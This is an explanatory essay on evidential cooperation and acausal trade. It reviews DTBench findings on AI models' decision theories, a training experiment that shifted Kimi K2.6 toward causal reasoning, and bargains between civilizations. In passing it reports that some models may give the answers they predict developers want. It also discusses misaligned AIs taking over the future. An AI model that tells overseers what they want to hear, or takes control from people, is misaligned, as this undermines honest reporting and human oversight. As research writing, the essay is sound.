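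One reason to expect convergence is that following a bad decision theory can lead to losses. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gave an example in 2021. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. She expected him to take at most one, so at least one box contains money. A causal decision theorist reasons that one of the boxes has at least an even chance of containing $3, which makes it worth $1.50 or more, and he buys it. But there is a 75% chance that she foresaw his choice and left that box empty, so on average he gets 75 cents for his dollar.

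A capable agent that kept losing money like this would presumably notice and change its behavior, but not necessarily enough to take part in ECL. A causal decision theorist can commit in advance to refusing such offers, because the commitment will affect the seller's future predictions, but no commitment he makes can affect civilizations that already exist elsewhere. He could correct every mistake that led to a loss he could see and still ignore distant civilizations. Experience alone therefore won't move reasoners towards ECL, and if they converge on it, they will have to be persuaded by argument.

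Argument has not yet brought humans to agree on decision theory. Philosophers have debated Newcomb's problem since 1969, and specialists lean towards causal decision theory while writers on acausal trade reject it. Perhaps they would agree if they were much cleverer or had a few thousand more years. Chi points out that evolution should, in the limit, favour causal decision theory, but not all humans accept it, so the process that produces a mind doesn't fully determine what that mind concludes.

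### Evidence from AI models

AI models offer a new way to study this, because researchers can put the same questions to many models of varying ability. In December 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions, now called DTBench, about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the current version has 407 questions that test understanding and have correct answers, and random guessing scores 40% on them. Another 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no correct answers.

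According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the 2024 study found that models were more likely to take one box if they understood decision theory better or scored higher on general tests of ability. Anthropic has since found the same trend among its own models. In 2026, members of the DTBench team calculated the correlation between understanding decision theory and rejecting causal decision theory. It was about 0.8 across all the models they tested, 0.55 among OpenAI's models, and 0.97 among Anthropic's.

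This could be because better reasoners converge on a non-causal theory, or because newer models were trained on more text from LessWrong, where such theories are popular, or on the output of other models that were. Some models may also be giving the answers they predict their developers want. One person who tested Claude Fable 5 found that it took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, but only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

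The researchers tested a more mundane explanation, that all models lean equally towards the evidential answer and the more capable ones are better at working out what it is. They compared models that understood a particular scenario equally well, and found that the generally more capable ones were still more likely to give the evidential answer. This result makes that explanation less likely, but doesn't rule out the influence of training data.

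The questions are also weaker evidence about ECL than they seem. Evidential and functional decision theory nearly always give the same answer on DTBench. Cooper, one of its creators, examined 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7's answers didn't fully match evidential decision theory, and judged that the two theories agree on 13 of them. Another 16 questions measure other things besides attitudes to decision theory. In one of these, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's code will produce an agent that behaves more like a causal decision theorist, and the model is asked whether the assistant has to warn her. Claude answered "no" all four times, which counts as a causal answer, though someone who rejects causal decision theory might easily give the same answer.

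This matters because the two theories may give different answers when the other party is an alien rather than a copy. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100, but nobody has worked out what that theory implies for ECL.

### Changing a model's mind by accident

We can't learn whether reasoners from different starting points would converge by studying models that learned from much the same text. A better test is to change the starting point. In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on games like the prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Two players who cooperated each got 1 point, and two who defected got nothing. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

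The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each by its average result against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group average. Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate. Each cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and averages 7/15, or about 0.47 points. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and averages 24/15, or 1.6 points. Training therefore favours defection, even though the model would do best if all 16 answers cooperated. By the end of training, every copy may defect and get nothing.

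The training also changed the model's answers outside the games. In 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal, and only 2 changed the other way.

No company is likely to train its models on so many twin dilemmas, and ordinary training with several AIs might have a much weaker effect, or one that developers could easily reverse. The experiment also can't show whether a far more capable model would reason its way back to its earlier opinions. But it shows that training can change a model's opinions in an abstract debate even when nobody intended to teach it philosophy. Such an accidental change might last in the case of ECL. An AI that follows causal decision theory may want its successors to take one box in future Newcomb problems,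 since building them that way affects the predictions, but it has no reason to make them cooperate with civilizations that already exist elsewhere.

### Can models be trusted with unfamiliar ideas?

Doing well at ECL requires both holding the right theory and judging how closely one's decisions are linked to someone else's. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that judgment in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. They had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, told each how similar it was to the other player on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each similarity level.

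Six of the models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change happening by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, but never cooperated at higher scores. The older GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. The models mostly explained that they were trying to do well for themselves, and at high similarity up to 96% of the explanations contained reasoning like Hofstadter's.

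So most of these models can follow the argument for cooperating with a similar player, but they were much worse at telling whether the similarity was real. In a second test, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how anyone will play. Only two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. In the first test, three models had cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

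This mistake is worrying in an AI that might have to decide whether aliens reason as it does. In the experiment, a wrong guess loses a few points in a game. With ECL, an AI that assumed similarity too readily could give away a large part of the future to civilizations that would never do the same for us. Cooperation was also much harder in games with more than two players, and ECL would involve an enormous number of players. But the models were small or inexpensive, and ten samples can reveal only large differences.

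In another set of experiments in 2026, the critic who arranged Bostrom's assumptions as a ladder tested whether written instructions could make a model give weight to cosmic norms. Six imaginary delegates with different ethical outlooks proposed amendments to a 37-clause document based on Anthropic's early principles for Claude, and an AI model combined these into a constitution for a superintelligence. The stated probability that a cosmic host exists was 90% in one version and 10% in another. Models then read a constitution and responded to 30 invented scenarios, usually three times each, choosing whether to put human welfare first, reduce suffering, or do what the host would want.

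Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's side 18% of the time without a constitution and 35% of the time with the 90% version. Among Anthropic's models, the same text moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 10 percentage points towards the host, moved Claude Opus 4.5 mainly towards reducing suffering, and hardly moved Claude Opus 4.6. With 30 scenarios, a change of 3 points is about one scenario, so only the larger shifts mean much.

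Another version of the constitution left out aliens and simulations and kept only the advice to choose policies that many similar agents could adopt. It moved Gemini 3 Pro by 25 points, compared with 17 for the original. This suggests that the model was responding to the decision theory and not just to the aliens and simulations. But the new version also left out an instruction to put the prevention of terrible suffering first. That instruction had kept several models from choosing the host in some scenarios, so removing it may explain some of the difference.

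In a separate exercise, three models discussed the constitution that gave the host a 10% probability. In both runs, Gemini insisted that the document expressed about 90% confidence, and in one it accused the others of hallucinating when they quoted the text correctly. The author couldn't reproduce this later, and it may have been a fault in one version of the model. AI models wrote all the scenarios, and a document that a model reads before answering may affect it far less than training would. Nobody knows the right answers, so the experiments can show that models differ but not which ones reason well.

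Dai's proposal depends most on the ability to weigh contested arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues tried to measure this ability in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026). They collected 560 short texts taking a position on a question in philosophy, decision theory or AI risk, along with 1,461 arguments against them. People rated the arguments, and the researchers scored models on how closely they matched the ratings. The best models scored well below what the researchers considered achievable. Claude Fable 5 had answered 98% of DTBench's factual questions correctly, so knowing what each decision theory recommends is evidently easier than judging the arguments for it.

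Scores have been rising steadily, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated in August 2026 that models would approach the limit of this test in about a year. That supports waiting, since competent philosophical help may arrive soon. But Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments, so a high score mainly shows that a model's ratings match Cooper's. If capable reasoners can disagree about philosophy indefinitely, a model that matched these ratings perfectly would be reproducing one side's judgment.

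### How much survival is cooperation worth?

Even if early work on cooperation does some good, it might take people or attention away from preventing disaster. Chi and Aldred acknowledge that work on getting AIs to take part in ECL might make alignment less likely to succeed. A simple model shows how much of that risk would be acceptable.

Let S be the probability that humanity survives with control of its future, and c the probability that it then cooperates with distant civilizations. Say that a surviving future is worth 1 without cooperation and 20% more with it, and that a lost future is worth nothing. The expected value is then

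S × (1 + 0.2c).

If S is 0.8 and c is 0.5, this comes to 0.88. Raising c by one percentage point adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0016. Lowering S by one percentage point subtracts 1.1 × 0.01 = 0.011. One more percentage point of cooperation therefore makes up for losing about 0.15 percentage points of survival (0.0016/0.011).

A project that raised the chance of cooperation from 50% to 60% would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of survival by less than about 1.4 percentage points. If cooperation added 50% to the value of the future, the low end of Oesterheld's guess, each percentage point of cooperation would be worth about 0.32 points of survival instead of 0.15.

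These figures include only what the project changes. If capable reasoners converge, our descendants will reach the same view of ECL with or without the project. Suppose the project adds 10 percentage points to the chance of cooperation if views depend on where they start, and nothing if they converge. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of convergence should expect the project to add 3 points on average, which justifies reducing the chance of survival by only about 0.4 points.

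The answer also changes if misaligned AIs would cooperate with distant civilizations, some of which share our values. Suppose an AI that took over would be as likely to cooperate as our descendants, and its cooperation would also be worth 0.2 to us. A lost future would then be worth 0.1 on average instead of nothing. The table shows how many points of survival one point of cooperation is worth under several assumptions.

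| Assumption | If survival is 80% likely | If survival is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| A lost future is worth nothing | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Misaligned AIs may cooperate too, but our work affects only surviving futures | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Misaligned AIs may cooperate too, and our work makes them equally more likely to | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A lost future is worth half as much as a surviving one without cooperation | 0.27 | 0.07 |

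The possibility that misaligned AIs will cooperate makes almost no difference unless our work can make it more likely. If it can, the expected value becomes S + 0.2c, and a point of cooperation is worth 0.2 points of survival however likely survival is. People who expect humanity to lose control therefore have little reason to plan what survivors should do for distant civilizations, but more reason to try to make any powerful AI cooperative. This formula assumes that a misaligned AI's cooperation would benefit us as much as our descendants' would, which seems optimistic. If the AI's cooperation were worth a tenth as much, the value of a point of cooperation at 80% survival would fall back to about 0.15 points of survival.

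The last row covers the idea that ECL might lead us to care about what a misaligned AI wants for itself. Finnveden would be surprised if ECL justified giving a random AI's values more than half the weight of our own, and thinks they may deserve much less, since our decisions may be poor evidence about what such AIs choose. Even at half weight, we would need almost four points of cooperation to justify giving up one point of survival.

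With numbers like these, work on cooperation is worth at most a small reduction in safety. Work that doesn't reduce safety is much easier to justify.

### Leaving the details for later

We could leave the details of acausal trade for later without ignoring the subject, by protecting the ability to decide them well. Finnveden wants humanity to become a healthy and philosophically competent civilization, and adds that we already had reason to want this. Chi and Aldred would postpone deciding exactly which agents to benefit and, for now, do things that help many value systems without giving up much of what we want.

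For AI developers, this might mean tracking how a model's views on decision theory change during training, as the Kimi experiment did, and correcting unintended changes, which Chi calls "silly path-dependencies". Developers can do this without knowing which theory is correct, as long as they notice when a model has adopted one for a bad reason, such as having played many games that rewarded defection. They could also avoid making a model's decision theory permanent, and check whether the model changes its mind in response to good arguments.

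Much of this would be useful even if ECL were mistaken. Cooper and colleagues want better conceptual reasoning mainly because they hope AIs will help people understand and reduce the risks from AI, where experiments can't settle many important questions. If they are right, the same work could raise the chances of both survival and wise cooperation, without a trade-off between them.

The field seems to have moved in this direction. CLR, where some of the research on ECL took place, no longer prioritises ECL. It gives no reason in its overview, so this is only weak evidence about the idea's merits. Cooper, Oesterheld and Chi, who have all written about or worked on ECL, now develop tests of conceptual reasoning at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

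The middle position depends on recognising competence in philosophy without already knowing the answers. If developers counted a model as competent because it agreed with them, they would pass on their own starting views, even if they meant to leave the question open. The middle position also does little for futures in which a misaligned AI takes over, because nobody will then be able to revisit what we left undecided. Any influence on how such an AI treats others has to come before it takes control. Leaving the details for later would also fail for any bargain that a civilization can make only while it doesn't know whether it will survive.

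## Are there bargains that must be made before the outcome is known?

Insurance is a familiar bargain that must be made before the outcome is known. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a fire policy because the homeowner fears losing everything and the insurer can spread the loss over many customers, but no insurer will sell a policy to cover a fire that has already happened.

A civilization in its acute risk period might want something similar. It could resolve to spend part of its resources, if it survives, on the values of civilizations that failed, and hope that survivors elsewhere do the same for it if it fails. Matolcsi's plan for survivors to reward merciful AIs is one version of this. Chi finds it plausible that we should want such an arrangement with other civilizations that haven't yet built superintelligence, but isn't sure whether people have to commit to it before they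 know the outcome.

### Two powers that don't know which will win

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through an example on Earth. Suppose the US and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a large enough lead in AI to take nearly everything, in which case the winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

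If value is the base-10 logarithm of the units a side holds, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. The gamble is then worth 2 on average, the same as having 100 units for certain. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

If the US has a probability p of winning, it should accept any guaranteed amount above 10^(4p) units, and China should accept any amount above 10^(4(1 − p)). The two can bargain over whatever remains of the 10,000 units after both minimums are met.

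| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | None |

Both sides prefer an even split to the gamble if the US's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, any deal has to favour the stronger side.

Waiting shrinks the surplus on average, whatever the odds are at the start, even though the weaker side's luck might improve. Suppose the US has an 80% chance of winning, which makes the surplus about 8,400 units, and the next piece of news is equally likely to move that chance to 65% or 95%. The surplus would then be about 9,600 or 3,700, which averages roughly 6,600. Forethought shows that this holds generally if both sides agree on the odds and update them rationally.

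The gains in this example come from risk aversion. If twice the resources were always twice as good, the gamble would be worth slightly more than 5,000 units and neither side would want to split. But people who don't mind risk can still trade if they care about different outcomes. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that the best future is the one with the most total welfare, in which case each unit of resources would do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. Each will have 50 units whichever view is right.

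Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the total view is right, in exchange for 6 of hers if it is wrong. His expected holdings rise from 50 units to 50.4, and the good Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. They can't make this deal once they know which view is right.

Great powers would have trouble enforcing such agreements, because the winner could keep everything. Forethought suggests that they could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, build AI systems that would enforce the terms even against their makers, or jointly create an armed force to uphold the deal. Forethought is unsure whether any of these methods would work but is more hopeful than not.

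### Without a meeting, a signature or a court

Distant civilizations can't inspect each other, retaliate or transfer anything. A surviving civilization can keep its side of a bargain only by acting in its own region, so a failed civilization benefits only if it cared about what happens there, or if doing so persuades the AI that defeated it to show mercy.

There may also be nobody left to pay. In the example on Earth, one side wins exactly when the other loses, but distant civilizations might all fail. Suppose each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or 1, values them as the two powers do, and follows a rule that survivors share equally with those that failed. The value of the pact then depends on how closely their fates are linked:

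| Who takes part | Value to each, in guaranteed units |
|---|---|
| One civilization alone | 100 |
| Two civilizations with independent risks | About 700 |
| A very large number with independent risks | About 5,000 |
| Any number that all survive or all fail together | 100 |

These numbers are illustrative, but the last row is a serious possibility. In a comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares says there is a decent chance that failures among civilizations like ours are very strongly correlated.

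The example also assumes that each civilization cares especially about its own fate. If a million others share our values, how fully those values are realized overall hardly depends on whether we survive, so they are already largely protected against our loss. The pact therefore appeals most to people who care about humanity in particular, or whose values are rare. Others could still gain from it if survivors can do a great deal for someone else's values with little sacrifice of their own.

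### How knowledge destroys influence

Distant civilizations can't sign agreements, so each can expect help only because others predict its choice or because its choice is evidence about theirs. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (EDT is evidential decision theory), Finnveden describes how learning can undermine the second reason. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power, and both would benefit from a deal that whoever gains it will help the other. If Alice learns that she is the one in power before she can commit, she may no longer have any reason to help Bob, who would then lose the deal's protection.

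Alice can also learn too much about what Bob has done. Suppose he is 70% likely to help if she does and 30% likely if she doesn't, which gives her 40 percentage points of influence over him. Once she finds out whether he has helped, both probabilities become 100% or both become zero, so she no longer has any influence. Finnveden writes elsewhere that people who follow evidential decision theory can influence only what they haven't yet learned about, so information can reduce their power. An AI that carefully surveyed distant civilizations before deciding whether to cooperate might no longer have an evidential reason to do so.

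But the two sides can safely find out how similar they are, even though finding out who has won would ruin the deal. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a test would show whether their choices are closely linked. If they are, paying makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to pay, which is worth $1.50. If they aren't, it makes the other only 10 points more likely to pay, which is worth 30 cents. If the two cases are equally likely, paying without the test loses 10 cents on average. Taking the test and paying only if the link is close gains an average of 25 cents before the cost of the test, so both should take it if it costs them less than that.

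This affects how a civilization should hand over decisions to an AI. Finnveden argues that an agent following evidential decision theory would want its successor to help those whose choices were linked to the original agent's choice, even if those choices aren't linked to the successor's. The successor could keep investigating those links, as long as it ignored the original agent's choice and everything that resulted from it.

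To see why, suppose Carol has 50 points of influence over Alice on average. A test might reveal that she has 100 points or none, with equal probability, but the average is still 50. If the successor also took Alice's actual choice into account, it would calculate Carol's influence as zero in every case and never help her. Finnveden assumes that the agents don't predict one another, and doesn't know exactly what algorithm such a successor should use.

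If this is right, people who don't yet know the outcome could preserve a bargain by building an AI that is disposed to keep it. An AI that instead applies evidential decision theory to everything it knows may learn that humanity survived and then see no reason to help anyone who didn't.

### Behind a veil of ignorance

Bostrom raises a similar concern about cosmic norms. Some of our self-interested reasons for following them may depend on particular kinds of uncertainty that our descendants won't share, even if knowing more might otherwise make them better placed to follow the norms. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be strong or weak has a selfish reason to want the strong to treat the weak well, and she may lose that reason when she learns that she is strong. Bostrom suggests that a moral being might want us to settle some matters early, from behind a "veil of ignorance", because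 self-interest and morality are more closely aligned then.

The phrase "veil of ignorance" comes from political philosophy. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that people who didn't know what position they would occupy in society, and who maximized expected utility, would choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's welfare. The philosopher John Rawls later argued that they would instead choose the one best for the worst off. Forethought thinks early deals about AI could have some of the fairness both were looking for, while later deals would mostly reflect who had won. But the veil is only partial, because people in rich countries and at leading AI companies already have some idea of where they are likely to end up.

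Bostrom's point gives selfish or partly selfish people a reason to act early. It matters less to people who would treat the weak well no matter what they learned about themselves.

### Paying at the cash machine

Defenders of logical decision theories reply that if a civilization's descendants reason properly, they will honour a good bargain after they know the outcome, whether or not anyone promised to.

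They often illustrate this with Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is stranded in a desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will take her to town only if he predicts she will pay him when she reaches a cash machine. Once she is in town, paying only loses her money. Neither a causal nor an evidential decision theorist would pay at that point, since she already knows she is safe. So the driver leaves her to die unless she can bind herself in advance. An agent following a logical decision theory pays, so she gets the ride.

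In the coin toss described earlier, which decision theorists call counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks for $100 on tails and gives $10,000 on heads to those who would have paid. With these amounts, a policy of paying is worthwhile if the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time. This case is harder than the traveller's because she has already had her life saved when she reaches the cash machine, while someone who pays after the coin lands tails gets nothing. A surviving civilization that pays for its share of the insurance is more like the person who pays on tails, so someone who would pay the driver might still refuse to pay for the insurance.

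Soares denies that any of this requires early commitments. In the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he says it is a common misconception that logical decision theory is about committing yourself while you lack knowledge. He would pay the driver because, when he stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. "I do not need a commitment mechanism", he writes. He expects some competent civilizations, once safe, to look for the points where their own history could have gone wrong and pay whoever could save the versions of them for whom it did, without having promised anything.

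Greenblatt, who had been arguing for the insurance, agreed with this account of the decision theory. He said he talks about what people "would have committed to" mainly because it is easier to understand. He added that nobody has to work out the details now, since all that matters is that we choose well if we survive. On this view, a partner would check what we would have done as survivors, and a declaration made today would make no difference.

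A large universe may make the reply easier to accept. If survival depends partly on luck, some civilizations very like ours survive and others fail, so both results of the coin toss occur somewhere. A survivor can then treat its own contribution as evidence that other survivors are contributing to help its failed counterparts. It doesn't have to be updateless to reason this way, but it must care about those counterparts and avoid learning what the other survivors chose.

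### Would the survivors honour it?

Real survivors may not reason as Soares does. In the same thread, DiGiovanni said that someone standing at the cash machine would be better off not paying, and saw no compelling reason to act as though worlds that turned out not to exist still mattered. Dai was puzzled that someone who cares only about the real world would ever want to bind their later self, who knows more about it. DiGiovanni answered that the two selves have different incentives, because the earlier one benefits if the driver predicts payment and the later one has already had the ride.

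Dai no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory either, though it still seems better to Dai than any other specific approach. Dai expects to follow it in the future, if at all, because it seems right at the time, not because of an earlier promise.

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto thinks it unlikely that most superintelligences will converge on the same high degree of updatelessness and be able to trade with all kinds of minds, including humans, from behind roughly the same veil of ignorance. There are endless policies between updating on everything and updating on nothing, which use some kinds of information and ignore others. Using information helps an agent adapt, but it also lets others exploit the way its choices depend on what it learns.

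Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid learning, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self still has to decide which later discoveries should change its conduct, and agents with different starting beliefs will decide this differently. This seems right, and it is important for insurance because two survivors could both be updateless and still disagree about whether they owe anyone anything.

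### How far back should an updateless agent go?

Suppose each survivor gives up 1 unit of value for the insurance and each failed civilization gains 3. If S is a civilization's chance of survival, joining is worthwhile when 3 × (1 − S) is greater than S, or when S is below 75%. A civilization might put its chance at 60% when it first understands the danger and at 90% a year before it is safe. It should join if it goes by the earlier estimate but not if it goes by the later one, and updatelessness alone doesn't determine which to use.

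Greenblatt would place the bargain much earlier. Soares had compared insuring humanity to letting a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour join a cancer insurance pool. Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten, before he had ever smoked. He imagined a society of selfish people in which everyone has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy. A ten-year-old who committed to giving up a millionth of her fortune if she became rich could secure excellent health care if she stayed poor, and the insurance pool would also profit.

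Soares thinks the offer would look suspicious to a competent civilization, because it would have to decide whether to join without using what it knows about its own competence. He compares this to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. An offer that requires ignoring a fact is worth accepting only if it gains you more than the fact would. You may lose nothing by ignoring a distant digit of pi, but ignoring how competent you are is much harder, because that affects all your reasoning, including your judgement of the offer. He expects competent civilizations to find better ways to insure themselves.

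Another commenter, James Faville, pointed out that the party to the deal would probably be a friendly superintelligence built by the survivors, since humans can't predict aliens or rescue them. Such an AI could presumably disregard how competent its makers had been without impairing its reasoning. This answers part of the objection, but a pool still loses resources when most of its members are doomed.

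Soares also estimated how much such insurance might provide. Suppose humanity would give up a millionth of its resources if it survived, one comparable civilization in a thousand survives, and the AI that defeats us demands a thousand times what it gives up, to cover its effort and competing offers. We could then expect to receive a trillionth of the universe if we fail. That is still an enormous amount, but Soares thinks correlated failures and rival bidders would reduce it to almost nothing compared with what benevolent aliens might do for us anyway. Greenblatt thinks that even if alignment turns out to be quite hard, more than one comparable civilization in a thousand will survive, which should be enough to rescue the rest.

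A commenter on Soto's post suggested ignoring what you have observed but using everything you have calculated. Under this rule, a civilization would honor the insurance bargain if it survived by luck, but not if it survived because alignment is easy for any civilization like it, since a good enough reasoner could have calculated that beforehand. The rule is attractive because no one loses by thinking clearly. But it would remove the protection we would most want if alignment turned out to be too hard for us. Soto replied that the line between observation and calculation isn't sharp, and that other agents might not respect it.

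### Would a promise help?

If our descendants are suitably updateless, they will honour a good bargain without an early promise from us. If they care only about their own situation once they know it, they may ignore the promise, and Dai doubts that anything we can do today deserves to be called a commitment. A promise therefore makes a difference only to descendants who wouldn't find the argument for honouring the bargain convincing enough on its own but would want to keep their ancestors' word. Such people exist, and Ben Pace, another commenter, has known adults who made lasting promises of this kind to themselves.

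If 30% of possible successors would carry out the bargain anyway, 20% would do so only if we had promised, and the rest never would, then a promise raises the chance that the bargain is carried out from 30% to 50%. Nobody knows the real proportions. People who can shape what their successors are like, for example by choosing how to train an AI, may have more influence than people who only leave them a message.

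A foolish early promise does more harm the more firmly it binds us. Forethought compares early deals to the long-term contracts that many societies forbid children to sign. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A civilization that pledged part of its future before understanding acausal trade could make a similar mistake and might be unable to recover what it gave up.

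Forethought's safeguards include an expiry date and a limit on how much anyone can pledge, perhaps 10% of their future resources. The parties could also agree to let a later AI model cancel the deal if it judges the deal poorly conceived. Forethought meant these safeguards for deals on Earth, but a civilization could apply most of them to itself.

### A stated and revocable intention

A cautious government or AI developer could publicly state that, if humanity keeps control of its future, it intends to consider spending a very small share of its resources, such as Greenblatt's one part in a million, on civilizations that lost control of theirs. The statement could record how likely survival seemed at the time of writing, and let wiser successors decide whom to help and how. It should not promise to give in to threats or to reward any particular conduct by a hypothetical AI.

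It is hard to decide when the successors should be allowed to withdraw the statement. If they can withdraw it for any reason, they can do so as soon as they know they are safe, and it provides no insurance, but if they can never withdraw it, they are bound by our mistakes. Forethought draws a useful distinction between regretting a deal because you lost and discovering that it was a bad deal given what you could have known when you made it. An insured homeowner whose house never burns down has no reason to complain about the premiums, but would have one if the policy turned out to exclude fires.

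Our successors could apply the same test by asking whether a reason for withdrawing would have persuaded us before we knew we would survive. A flaw in the decision theory would pass, as would evidence that the payments invite extortion, but the fact that we survived and no longer need the insurance would not. If they discover that alignment was always going to be easy for us, the test gives no clear answer, because we could in principle have worked that out beforehand but didn't. Any statement we write now should mention that case and let them decide it.
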